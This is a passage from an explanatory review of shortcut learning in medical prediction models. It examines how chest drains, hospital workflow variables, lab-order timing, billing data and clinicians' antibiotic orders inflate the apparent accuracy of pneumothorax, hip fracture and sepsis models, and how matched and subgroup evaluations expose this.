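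Wang and colleagues say they can't separate two possible causes of the fall. The model may have picked up signs of a patient's history from the image, or healthy patients with worrying histories may have X-rays that are harder to tell apart from diseased ones. Their second analysis suggests that how hard the images are to classify matters. They kept all the patients but weighted them so that history no longer predicted the disease. Performance fell again, but by less, and the fall was statistically significant for only six of 13 labels.

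A drop in performance at a new hospital is just as ambiguous, and the absence of a drop can also mislead. Zech and colleagues point out that a model trained on messy labels may score better on an external set of clear-cut cases selected by a doctor. The easier test could then hide the drop caused by a shortcut that no longer works.

The choice of second hospital therefore matters as much as the decision to test at one. If developers suspect that a pneumonia model relies on bedside imaging, they will learn little from another hospital where bedside films are labeled with pneumonia more often than standard ones. They would learn more from an archive like Stanford's, where bedside films had pneumonia labels less often, because a model that raised its estimate for every bedside film would lose accuracy there.

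## Chest drains: do more data, finer labels and newer models remove the problem?

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, appears on an X-ray as a thin line where the edge of the lung has pulled away from the chest wall. Doctors may monitor a small one, insert a chest drain, or operate. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe untreated pneumothoraces as life-threatening and treated ones as usually benign.

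Doctors insert a chest drain after diagnosing a pneumothorax, so the patients who most need detection don't have a drain yet and may still be waiting for someone to read their X-ray. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* reports that at a Munich hospital, X-rays showing a pneumothorax waited an average of 90 minutes for a radiologist's report, although reading one takes a minute or two. Software could move these X-rays to the front of the queue, but patients would gain little if it mostly picked out the ones with drains.

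### What a good average concealed

*Hidden stratification* occurs when a model's good average performance conceals poor performance in a subgroup. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found an example in a copy of CheXNet, a well-known convolutional network trained on the NIH archive. The archive labels pneumothorax but not drains. A radiologist looked through the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without drains. Oakden-Rayner then labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set by whether they showed a drain.

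The model's AUC was 0.87 for all pneumothoraces, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Drains appeared in 80% of the cases, so the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. Even with the cut-off set so low that it flagged half of the images without a pneumothorax, the model missed 15% of the undrained cases, compared with 1% of the drained ones.

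The researchers also clustered the pneumothorax images by the model's internal activity, without using drain labels. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in a cluster where the model made few errors and 17% of those in a cluster where it made many. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) closely reproduced the gap in AUC using drain labels from a different source, a detector trained on reports from the Boston archive.

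These results don't prove that the drain caused the whole gap. Small untreated pneumothoraces are subtle, and radiologists often miss them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the gap. A model that ignored drains could still do worse on patients without them if their pneumothoraces were harder to see.

### More training images

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the comparison with a network trained on Stanford's CheXpert archive. They varied the number of training images from 4,000 to 24,000, half of them labelled as pneumothorax. Each test compared 300 pneumothorax images with 300 images that showed neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. These are the average AUCs over three training runs:

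| Training images | Stanford, with drains | Stanford, without drains | NIH, with drains | NIH, without drains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.802 | 0.698 | 0.753 | 0.582 |
| 8,000 | 0.831 | 0.722 | 0.768 | 0.633 |
| 16,000 | 0.848 | 0.758 | 0.768 | 0.644 |
| 24,000 | 0.847 | 0.767 | 0.811 | 0.655 |

Six times as much data improved detection in both groups, but the gap at Stanford narrowed only from 0.104 to 0.080. On the NIH images it went from 0.171 to 0.156, a change well within the variation between runs. The largest training set was only about a tenth of CheXpert, so the experiment can't rule out a smaller gap with far more images. However, CheXNet was trained on the much larger NIH archive and still showed a gap of 0.17.

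The table also shows that drains can hide a model's weakness at a new hospital. Moving the largest model from Stanford to the NIH images lowered its AUC by 0.036 for patients with drains and by 0.112 for those without. A developer who tested the model mainly on patients with drains would miss most of the decline.

### The drain or the difficulty?

Researchers also need to know which patients without a collapsed lung have drains, so they can separate the effect of the drain from the difficulty of the image. A patient whose lung has re-expanded may still have a drain for a while, and a model that relies on drains would probably give a false alarm for that patient.

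The Munich study made this comparison on 3,062 X-rays of patients lying down. Drains appeared in 507 of the 677 cases with a pneumothorax on one side (75%) and in 293 of the 2,302 images without a pneumothorax (13%). A program that looked only for drains would have had an AUC of 0.81 on these images. An early prototype from the same project, trained on the NIH archive, reached only 0.726.

The early prototype did no better than chance at distinguishing patients with undrained pneumothoraces from healthy patients with drains. This was true even for pneumothoraces more than 2 cm wide, so subtle disease can't easily explain the failure. Size was also nearly unrelated to treatment in Munich, with drains in 75% of the smallest pneumothoraces, 78% of the middle group and 72% of the largest. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* found that CheXNet also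 performed poorly on undrained cases of every size and did notably better as the proportion with drains increased.

The project then tested whether showing a model where the disease is would help. The early prototype learned from outlines of the detached lung lining on 47% of its pneumothorax training images, and the final prototype had outlines on all of them.

| | All one-sided pneumothoraces | With drains | Without drains |
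|---|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | 0.726 | 0.767 | 0.601 |
| Final prototype | 0.877 | 0.892 | 0.831 |

The gap fell from 0.166 to 0.061, although the final prototype was trained on a third fewer images. For pneumothoraces wider than 1 cm, a drain no longer made a significant difference to detection. The effect persisted in smaller pneumothoraces, perhaps because the training set left out those too small to outline.

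This is good evidence that better annotation can reduce reliance on drains, even when nobody labels the drains. However, the outlines may not explain all of the reduction, because the final prototype also trained on images from several additional hospitals. The researchers, some of whom worked for the manufacturer Siemens Healthineers, did not test a version trained on those images without the outlines.

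### A commercial program with 124 labels

Seah and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that models trained on hospital images can detect pneumothorax in patients without a chest drain. They tested Annalise CXR, a commercial program whose 124 labelled findings include drains, on 2,557 chest examinations. Its AUC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981 overall and 0.986 among patients without a drain. For tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe towards the other side, the figures were 0.997 and 0.998.

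Seah and colleagues counted a subgroup as inferior only if its AUC might plausibly be more than 0.05 below the overall figure, and no subgroup met that criterion. The largest drop was in patients who were not upright, for whom the AUC for simple pneumothorax was 0.968. Seah and colleagues note that this was the only subgroup whose defining feature was not among the program's 124 labels. They call this circumstantial evidence that comprehensive labelling helps, although a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down.

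The labels were much better than those in the NIH archive. Three specialist chest radiologists examined every case, with access to earlier and later images, the clinical reports and any reports of chest CT scans. They labelled the drains as well as the disease. The test images came from an Australian radiology company and the Boston archive, and none of the patients had images in the training set.

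Annalise.ai, which makes the program, paid for the study, and nine of the 11 authors were its employees or on secondment to it. One of them was also among the three radiologists who set the labels. Oakden-Rayner, another co-author, declared no interests. The company's involvement doesn't make the result wrong, but an independent repeat would be valuable, especially because the test and training images came from the same population.

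The result answers the simplest form of the objection, because a program that only recognised drains could not score 0.986 when neither the diseased nor the healthy patients had one. The test included only 65 undrained simple pneumothoraces, but the 95% confidence interval was 0.979 to 0.992, far above CheXNet's 0.77.

The study doesn't show that the drain label made the difference. Annalise CXR also differed from CheXNet in its training images, label quality and network design, and the study included no version trained without the drain label. The study also provides little evidence about false alarms. Only about 180 of the roughly 2,400 examinations without a simple pneumothorax showed a drain, so a problem with those patients would barely affect the overall AUC. The published results don't include the comparison between undrained patients and healthy patients with drains, on which the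 early Munich prototype failed.

*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment in which a clinician warned an AI coding agent about the drain shortcut. The agent trained a drain detector and used its output in building a new pneumothorax model. For patients without drains, the new model had a higher AUC than the model built without the warning: 0.898 versus 0.701 on images from Nagoya, Japan, and 0.963 versus 0.873 on the public VinDr-CXR collection.

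At its recommended setting, the new model detected 68% of undrained pneumothoraces and 55% of drained ones, whereas models usually detect drained ones more often. That is a sensible trade-off for an emergency department, but according to the agent's user guide, nobody has validated the model for patients who already have a drain. The agent changed several parts of the training at once, so the experiment is evidence for the combined changes, not for the drain labels alone.

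### Models trained on images and reports

Unlike CheXNet and Annalise CXR, CLIP-type models learn directly from written reports. They have one network for images and one for text, trained so that an image and its own description produce similar lists of numbers. A researcher can then classify an X-ray without training the model further, by checking whether its numbers are closer to those for "Chest Pneumothorax" or "Chest No Findings".

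*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these models on the NIH images. It used a score based on precision (the share of flagged images that show the disease) and sensitivity, adjusted so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Five models scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on pneumothoraces with drains than on those without.

According to the abstract, all six models did worse without drains, but the results section lists CXR-CLIP as an exception. This is poor evidence that CXR-CLIP resists the shortcut. Its AUC for pneumothorax on the Boston images was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, so it may have been unable to recognise the disease. The other five results are ambiguous in the same way as CheXNet's, because the researchers did not compare pneumothoraces of equal size.

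All six models also gave miscalibrated probabilities, and three gave almost every image a probability near 50%. Two of those three still ranked patients reasonably well, but a doctor could learn little from the percentage itself.

One of the two was MedCLIP. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues examined it in August 2026 in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They kept its image network fixed and trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity. The final classifier had an AUC of 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. It was overconfident in both groups, slightly less so for patients with drains.

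The gap of 0.028 and CheXNet's 0.17 probably measure different things, so the smaller figure doesn't necessarily show an improvement. Pedersen and colleagues also divided the images without a pneumothorax by drain status. Everyone in their drained group, diseased or healthy, is supposed to have a drain, so detecting it can't help a model rank them. Even a model that relied heavily on drains might show no gap. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues compared pneumothorax patients with and without drains against the same undrained healthy patients, so detecting drains directly raises a model's score for the drained group.

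The MedCLIP result therefore neither establishes nor rules out the shortcut. Pedersen and colleagues found further signs of it in how the classifiers' confidence changed from layer to layer, but they urge caution because of errors in the data, including the drain labels.

### How reliable are the drain labels?

Most of this research depends on labels that the original archives lack. Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues labelled drains in NIH pneumothorax images for *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (2023). Two of the researchers, who had no medical training, studied guides to medical tubes and then separately examined 3,709 images. They kept the 3,543 on which both were certain. A detector trained on these labels had an AUC of about 0.90 against a radiologist's labels.

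The drain labels cover only patients with pneumothorax. Sourget and colleagues trained a detector on these labels to find drains in other patients, and Pedersen and colleagues reused its output. The detector is good, but when Pedersen's team checked five images by eye, it had missed a drain in three. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, and the team did not present them as a random sample.

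The counts in their paper suggest a larger problem, which is that the detector reports drains that aren't there. It reported a drain in 10,494 of the 22,931 NIH test images without a pneumothorax, or 46%. In Munich, where every patient was lying down and many were critically ill, the figure was 13%. Zhao and colleagues, whose detector was also trained on the Cheplygina labels, expected 16% of false alarms to fall on images with drains if drains had no influence. That implies that about 16% of their images without a pneumothorax had a drain. If the true figure for the NIH images is close to that, most of the drains reported in those without a pneumothorax aren't there.

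Errors like these usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a model's true AUC is 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without, and that 20% of the pneumothorax images in each group belong in the other. If the errors are unrelated to the model's scores and both groups are compared with the same healthy patients, the measured AUCs will be about 0.91 and 0.80, a gap of 0.10 instead of 0.17. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − *e* − *f*, where *e* and *f* are the mislabelled shares of the two groups.

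Real errors may not be random. A detector is most likely to miss a faint drain or one at the edge of the image, and a pneumothorax model may miss it too. If so, the model would score the image as if it had no drain, and the detector's mistake would distort the comparison less than a random error would.

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) tests a training method on the drain shortcut. It used a drain detector with an AUC of 0.84, measured on only 60 images, and discarded the cases where the detector was uncertain. That should reduce mistakes, but it also skews the sample towards images where a drain is clearly present or clearly absent. Zhao and colleagues report 97.1% accuracy for their detector, but they used its output to build their improved model. If they also used that output to divide the test images, the detector's mistakes would affect both the model and its evaluation.

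Disease labels can be wrong in ways that favour the shortcut. Some NIH images labelled as pneumothorax show a drain after the air has gone. A model can match these labels only by detecting the drain or something else associated with treatment, and a model that correctly found no pneumothorax would be scored as wrong. This may explain part of the high AUC on drained patients.

Oakden-Rayner's published figures are slightly inconsistent. If every comparison used the same healthy images, the overall AUC should be the average of the two subgroup AUCs, weighted by the number of cases in each. With drains in 80% of cases, that average is 0.91, but the published overall AUC is 0.87. The Munich figures do fit this rule. Different comparison images or exclusions could explain the mismatch. The gap between the subgroups is too large for the mismatch to cast doubt on its existence, but its exact size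 is less certain than the two decimal places suggest.

Cheplygina and colleagues recommend non-expert labels for training but warn against using them to claim that one algorithm outperforms another. By that standard, the Seah and Munich studies have the best evidence, because radiologists or supervised annotators examined the test images for drains.

### Large general models and report generators

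Large vision-language models that answer questions in words sometimes fail in the opposite way. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked open models whether NIH X-rays showed particular diseases. Lingshu-7B detected pneumothorax in 67% of the 432 images labelled with it, and MedGemma-4B in 38%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B detected it in none, and often described a normal lung in fluent medical language.

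Qwen reported a drain in 53% of a sample of 150 of these images. It apparently recognised many of the tubes and still answered "no" to pneumothorax every time, so its failure can't come from treating a drain as proof of the disease. The internal activity of both failing models contained signs of pneumothorax, but these did not lead to a "yes".

Increasing model size helped some models more than others. MedGemma's detection rate rose to 57% in a version with 27 billion parameters, while a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen reached only 4%. These are open models, and several are well behind the best commercial systems of late 2026.

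Kale and Bajwa repeated the test on SIIM-ACR, a collection in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax. Lingshu detected 86% and MedGemma 47%, while the two failing models again detected none. Unlike the original labels, the outlines confirm that the disease was visible. But the drains are still in the images, and Kale and Bajwa did not report results separately for patients with and without them. The collection also doesn't test the models at a new hospital, because its images come from the NIH archive.

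Report generators can make the same kind of error. *Sage-Med* (2026), which presents a new medical model, includes a case in which the radiologist described a chest drain and a small persistent pneumothorax. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol correctly reported the drain but then wrote "No pneumothorax." Sage-Med's own model reported both. The case shows that a current commercial model can mention a drain without inferring the disease from it. Because the developers chose the case to display their model, it can't be used to estimate how often either model makes this mistake.

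Other current systems do report diseases that are no longer visible. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial models on scans and photographs of several parts of the body. They digitally erased each lesion and, for comparison, made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image. The models still reported the finding on 41% to 62% of the images with the lesion erased, compared with 9% to 31% of unedited images without a lesion and none of the blank images.

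Some erasures may have left traces of the disease, but on 20 images where specialists agreed that the lesion was gone, the nine models still reported it 43% of the time on average. They may have been responding to the surrounding anatomy, to other signs of illness or to devices such as drains. Gurram and colleagues erased the lesions but not the devices, so their results can't distinguish these explanations. For pneumothorax, removing the drain and leaving the lung unchanged would be more informative.

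## Hip fractures: does a prediction built on suspicion help the clinician?

Image archives often lack labels for chest drains, so researchers who study them have to add the labels years later. Badgeley and colleagues had fuller records for their hip fracture study. Mount Sinai's files listed the scanner, the department, the urgency of the order and the doctor's reason for it, so the researchers could compare patients with and without fractures who had received similar care.

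A doctor needs much the same comparison, because she already knows that her patient is 80 and has fallen. A fracture model gives her new information only if it can distinguish his risk from that of other 80-year-olds who fell.

### Predicting fractures without the picture

The study covered 23,602 hip X-rays of 9,024 patients from 2008 to 2016. About 3% of the X-rays (779) had a fracture label. For each X-ray, the researchers collected five patient variables (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 hospital variables, including the scanner, the date, the technician and the priority of the order.

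Software extracted "pain" and "fall" from the doctor's written reason for the order, so both partly reflect what the doctor chose to mention. Patients with fractures were less likely than others to have pain on record, possibly because a doctor who had written "fall" didn't bother to add that the hip hurt.

To build the models, the researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and ran it through a network already trained on everyday photographs. The network converted each X-ray into 2,048 numbers, which the researchers condensed into ten, called principal components, that kept 68% of the variation. They then used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to make each yes-or-no prediction from those ten numbers.

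The pixels predicted all 19 variables better than chance, with AUCs as high as 1.00 for the scanner model and 0.79 for order priority. Fifteen of the 19 were in turn associated with fracture, and the other four were associated with it on at least one scanner. The researchers then compared how well different kinds of information predicted a fracture:

| Information used | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
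| Image | 0.78 |
| Patient variables | 0.79 |
| Hospital variables | 0.89 |
| Patient and hospital variables | 0.87 |
| Image and patient variables | 0.86 |
| Image, patient and hospital variables | 0.91 |

These predictions used only information the hospital had by the time of the X-ray, which excludes later clues such as how quickly a radiologist read it. The hospital variables still predicted fractures much better than the image did, and adding the image did not improve the predictions.

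### Matching healthy patients to injured ones

Badgeley and colleagues used case-control matching, a standard method in epidemiology, to find out whether the image model was detecting fractures or the circumstances around them. They kept all 207 fracture images in the test set and matched each with the most similar image without a fracture, using no image twice. They measured similarity by Gower's method, which combines differences across many variables, including numbers such as age and categories such as scanner model.

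A model that relies on the matched variables should then fall towards an AUC of 0.5. The researchers did not retrain the model. They changed only the healthy images in the test. The counts come from Badgeley and colleagues' preprint:

| How they chose the healthy images | AUC | Fractures flagged | Healthy images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 | 155 of 207 (75%) | 49 of 209 (23%) |
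| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 161 of 207 (78%) | 68 of 198 (34%) |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 | 155 of 207 (75%) | 95 of 209 (45%) |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 | 153 of 207 (74%) | 128 of 204 (63%) |

The fracture images are the same in every row, so the model flagged about three-quarters of them each time. But it flagged healthy patients more often as their circumstances more closely resembled those of the injured. With everything matched, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC ran from 0.46 to 0.58, which includes 0.5, the AUC expected from guessing.

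Matching on age and sex alone would have missed the problem, because the AUC dropped only when the researchers also matched on falls, pain and body mass index. They noticed that this also evened out the odds of fracture between the two main scanners, which could happen if the hospital sent patients who had fallen to a different scanner. Part of the drop to 0.67 may therefore come from the scanner rather than the patients' bodies.

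Some of the drop could instead be because the matched healthy hips were harder to read. Older bones are an unlikely explanation, because matching on age and sex lowered the AUC by only 0.01. The confidence interval may also be too narrow, because the final set contained 411 images from only 186 patients, and two images of the same hip provide less information than images of two different hips.

The images may still have contained useful information about fractures, because the AUC of 0.52 describes only one model, which had learned its weights from unmatched patients. Adding the image to the patient and hospital variables in a new model raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.91. The new model could weight the image features according to what they added to the records. The image may also have filled gaps in those records, since about a third of the X-rays had no department listed.

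### A model that passed the same test

The same paper contains a contrary result. *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (Gale, Carneiro and colleagues, 2017) described a model from Adelaide with an AUC of 0.994. Badgeley and colleagues matched that model's test images in the same way, and its AUC stayed at 0.99.

The Adelaide records had fewer variables to match on, so matching may not have removed every hospital clue. The remaining clues could hardly explain an AUC of 0.99, though, because the full set of hospital variables reached only 0.89 at Mount Sinai, and such variables were more weakly linked to fracture in Adelaide. Most of the Adelaide model's accuracy must have come from the appearance of the bone in the images.

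Badgeley and colleagues list many differences that could explain why one model failed and the other passed:

| | Mount Sinai | Adelaide |
|---|---|---|
| Images | About 23,600 | About 50,000 |
| Share with a fracture | 3% | 12% |
| Patients | Emergency, wards and outpatients | Emergency only |
| Labels | Software reading the reports | Partly checked by hand |
| What the classifier received | Whole X-ray, 299 × 299 pixels | Hip joint, 1,024 × 1,024 pixels |

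The Adelaide team first trained one network to find the hip joint and crop the image around it, then trained a second to look for a fracture there. Cropping removed clues at the edges and let the team use nearly 12 times as many pixels to show a smaller area.

The Adelaide team trained on roughly eight times as many fractures, but the number alone may not have been decisive. Badgeley and colleagues cite a study of enlarged hearts in which performance stopped improving after about 200 positive examples, and their own training set had 572. A fracture is usually harder to see than an enlarged heart, so the comparison is only suggestive.

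Compressing each X-ray to ten components may have mattered more. This compression keeps the features that vary most from image to image, and here those features mostly reflected the scanner, which was the best predictor of eight of the ten components. A small crack changes few pixels, so the 32% of variation that the researchers discarded could have included much of the evidence for it. They acknowledge this limit and explain that they simplified the models to train many of them quickly, not to build the best possible fracture detector.

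Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so we can't tell from the contrast which of them matters. But a model trained on hospital X-rays can evidently detect fractures without depending on the recorded circumstances, which supports the view that this kind of confounding comes from particular datasets and designs. The Mount Sinai result is also a poor guide to today's models, since even in 2017 a better-designed system didn't have this fault.

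The Adelaide approach passed a matched test, but its safety remained an open question. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) examined a hip fracture model trained on films from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. They compared it with five radiologists, tested it on images from Stanford and looked for unusual behaviour. According to Health Imaging's *Researchers cite safety concerns after uncovering 'harmful behavior' of fracture-detecting AI model*, the model did exceptionally well on the external images but made troubling errors on atypical anatomy.

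*Holding artificial intelligence to account* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2022) reports that the audit also found lower sensitivity at the operating point, the cut-off score the team had fixed in advance for flagging an image. A model can rank patients well and still miss fractures because its cut-off is wrong for the patients being scanned.

### Counting one fall twice

A doctor who adds a model's score to what she already knows may count the same fact twice. Suppose that a recent fall triples the odds of a hip fracture, and that the model's score for a patient who has fallen multiplies the odds by six. Only a factor of two comes from the bone. The other factor of three comes from the fall, which she already knows about and which the model detected through the image, perhaps from the scanner the hospital uses for injured patients.

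The starting odds are 0.03 / 0.97, or 0.031. A doctor who treats the fall and the score as independent evidence multiplies by both:

0.031 × 3 × 6 = 0.56, a probability of about 36%

The correct calculation counts the fall once:

0.031 × 3 × 2 = 0.19, a probability of about 16%

If the model had learned nothing about the bone, its score would multiply the odds of a fracture by three, and the doctor would raise her estimate from 8% to 22%. She would think the X-ray had confirmed her suspicion, when the score only reflected that suspicion.

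The same mistake can falsely reassure her. Suppose having no recorded fall halves the odds of a fracture, and the model's score halves them again for the same reason. She would estimate the risk at 0.8% instead of 1.5%. A hip fracture in an older patient with no obvious fall is easy to miss, and here the model would make missing it more likely.

Multiplying the two factors is valid only if the score is unrelated to the fall both among patients with fractures and among patients without them. In the log-odds formula given earlier, the doctor needs the term for findings alone, but the model's score also includes part of the workflow term.

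Badgeley and colleagues simulated this mistake with naive Bayes, a method that combines pieces of evidence as if they were independent. Naive Bayes stood in for a doctor who receives the image model's score and adds what she knows about the patient. The researchers compared it with a joint model that learned from the image and the records together, so it could account for the overlap between them.

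| Information | Records only | Image score added as if independent | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient variables | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Patient and hospital variables | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Adding the score naively worked slightly but significantly worse than joint modelling, and better than leaving the image out. The preprint also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of flagged images show a fracture as the cut-off varies. With all the variables, this area was 0.14 for the records alone, 0.33 for the naive combination and 0.40 for the joint model, so double counting lost only part of the image's value.

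These figures may understate the harm. Both measures depend only on how patients rank by risk. A doctor who puts the risk at 36% instead of 16% for every patient of a certain kind might still rank most patients correctly, but could order scans or operations that the true risk doesn't justify. The simulation also involved no doctors, who might discount a score they distrust or give it too much weight.

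Experiments with human readers show that a fracture model can help. A commercial program called OsteoDetect raised readers' AUC from 0.84 to 0.89, according to a US Food and Drug Administration letter cited by Badgeley and colleagues. In *Automatic Hip Fracture Identification and Functional Subclassification with Deep Learning* (2019), senior residents using a hip model came close to the accuracy of unaided specialists. That model had a sensitivity of 92.7% and a specificity of 95.0% on images cropped to the hip. But if readers in such an experiment don't get the patient history they would have in a clinic, a model that recovers part of it from the image will look more useful than it is.

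### Laboratory orders and hospital bills

Medical records separate the doctor's actions from the patient's measurements more cleanly than X-rays do. The clearest case is Agniel and colleagues' study of Boston laboratory tests, in which the timing of an order often predicted survival better than the result. Patients with a normal white blood cell count less than a day after their previous test had a survival rate of 78.9%, compared with 95.3% for patients with a high count who had gone at least a year without a test.

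For 210 tests, the researchers had enough patients with two consecutive results to study the time between them. For 127 of these tests, a model that used both timing and results outperformed models that used either alone.

Doctors order tests for reasons besides suspicion. Twenty-two tests were associated with higher survival, including cholesterol tests that doctors typically order at routine check-ups. Early-morning tests were more common among inpatients, which accounted for some of the link between the time of a test and survival.

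Agniel and colleagues point out that no clinician would delay a blood test to improve a patient's chance of survival, but they suggest that others could use such a prediction. Researchers with billing data but no test results could use short gaps between tests to guess which results were abnormal. Insurers could improve their cost forecasts, and policy makers could look for overused tests. None of these people know what the doctor knew when she ordered the test.

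Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how far a model could get on doctors' actions with almost nothing else. They used 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. Their model received basic facts about the patient and the admission, and a list of everything the hospital charged for on the first day, such as a heart tracing or a blood test. It received no test results, vital signs or notes. They compared it with a published model trained on full medical records:

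| Outcome | First-day charges | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe the shortfall as modest and suspect that models trained on full records owe much of their accuracy to clinicians' decisions. For deaths, though, the gap is larger than it looks. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the model with an AUC of 0.89 ranks them in the wrong order 11% of the time. The model trained on full records, with an AUC of 0.95, does so 5% of the time, which is less than half as often.

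Two models can also reach similar accuracy from different information. The full-record model might have used blood pressure, while the charges model used an order for a drug that raises it. The comparison was also rough. The full-record model covered only two hospitals and had a full 24 hours of data, while the charges model might have had half an hour of data for a patient admitted late at night. The results show that doctors' actions are enough for a good prediction, but not that other models depend on them.

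A second experiment supports the suspicion more directly. A charges model trained only on heart attack patients predicted their outcomes better than one trained on all patients. The researchers think this is because the same order means different things in different illnesses, so the model works better once a doctor has made the diagnosis. They think such models are useful for planning staff and beds, where a manager wants to know how sick a hospital's patients are overall and doesn't need to find anything the doctors missed.

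### Sepsis alerts before the doctor acts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals use software that continually estimates each patient's risk. One widely used program, made by the records company Epic, included antibiotic orders among its inputs. A doctor who prescribed antibiotics because she suspected sepsis could therefore raise the score that was meant to warn her.

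In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) checked whether the models' warnings came before clinicians suspected sepsis. They studied 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test for poor oxygen supply) as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the formal definition.

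| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of suspicion as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before anyone had acted, a flagged patient was no more likely to have sepsis than a random patient. Co-author Donna Tjandra says in Smith's university article, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions*, that testing a model on data from after someone has acted can make it look strong but "does not align with what would aid clinicians in practice".

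The model's use of doctors' orders doesn't explain the whole drop. Early in a stay, less is known about the patient, and the illness may be less advanced. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without the current doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they moved the test back to before the first sign of suspicion. The AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15 and theirs by 0.09, so most of the drop in Epic's model might have happened even without the doctors' orders.

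Epic released a second version in 2022, and it does much better on this test. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for scores from before patients met the sepsis definition, and from 0.80 to 0.90 for scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Among the sepsis cases the model flagged, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first such order, depending on the health system.

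This is the best evidence that developers can build a model whose accuracy does not depend on those orders, but it doesn't rule out that the model relies on subtler signs of clinicians' suspicion. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, published in 2026, lists medication, procedures and nurses' assessments among the new version's inputs. A worried nurse may assess a patient more often, or a doctor may order a scan, hours before anyone orders a culture.

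The new study's definition of sepsis required both a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected would count as not having it. The study therefore can't show whether the model finds cases that doctors miss entirely. The alerts were also live, so an alert could lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which would help the patient meet the definition used to judge whether the alert was correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in how often patients met the definition after the new model arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

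*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) avoided that feedback by testing the new version while its scores were hidden from staff. Across 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, the AUC was 0.86 when calculated from each patient's highest score. The comparison favoured the model because the study took the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and from the whole stay for everyone else.

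When they instead asked, hour by hour, whether a recent score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. These hospitals used the model without local tuning. Wong and colleagues tested tuned versions and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 using a similar hourly measure over a 12-hour window, but staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case.

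A sepsis alert that comes before the patient meets the formal definition may still come after a doctor would have acted. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition. In the Boston study, the median warning came two hours before the patient met it.

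### Who gains from a doctor's suspicion

The laboratory and billing studies leave little doubt that clinicians' suspicion predicts illness. But a prediction helps a doctor only if it adds to what she already knows, and the doctor who ordered the test knows her own suspicion better than any model can infer it.

The clinician needs to know how accurate a model is among patients with similar circumstances. The Mount Sinai model had an AUC of 0.78 for someone who knew nothing about the patient and 0.52 for someone who knew all the matched variables. A real doctor is somewhere between the two, because she knows about the patient's fall but perhaps not which scanner the hospital uses for which patients. The Adelaide model scored 0.99 either way, so it could help her whatever she already knew.

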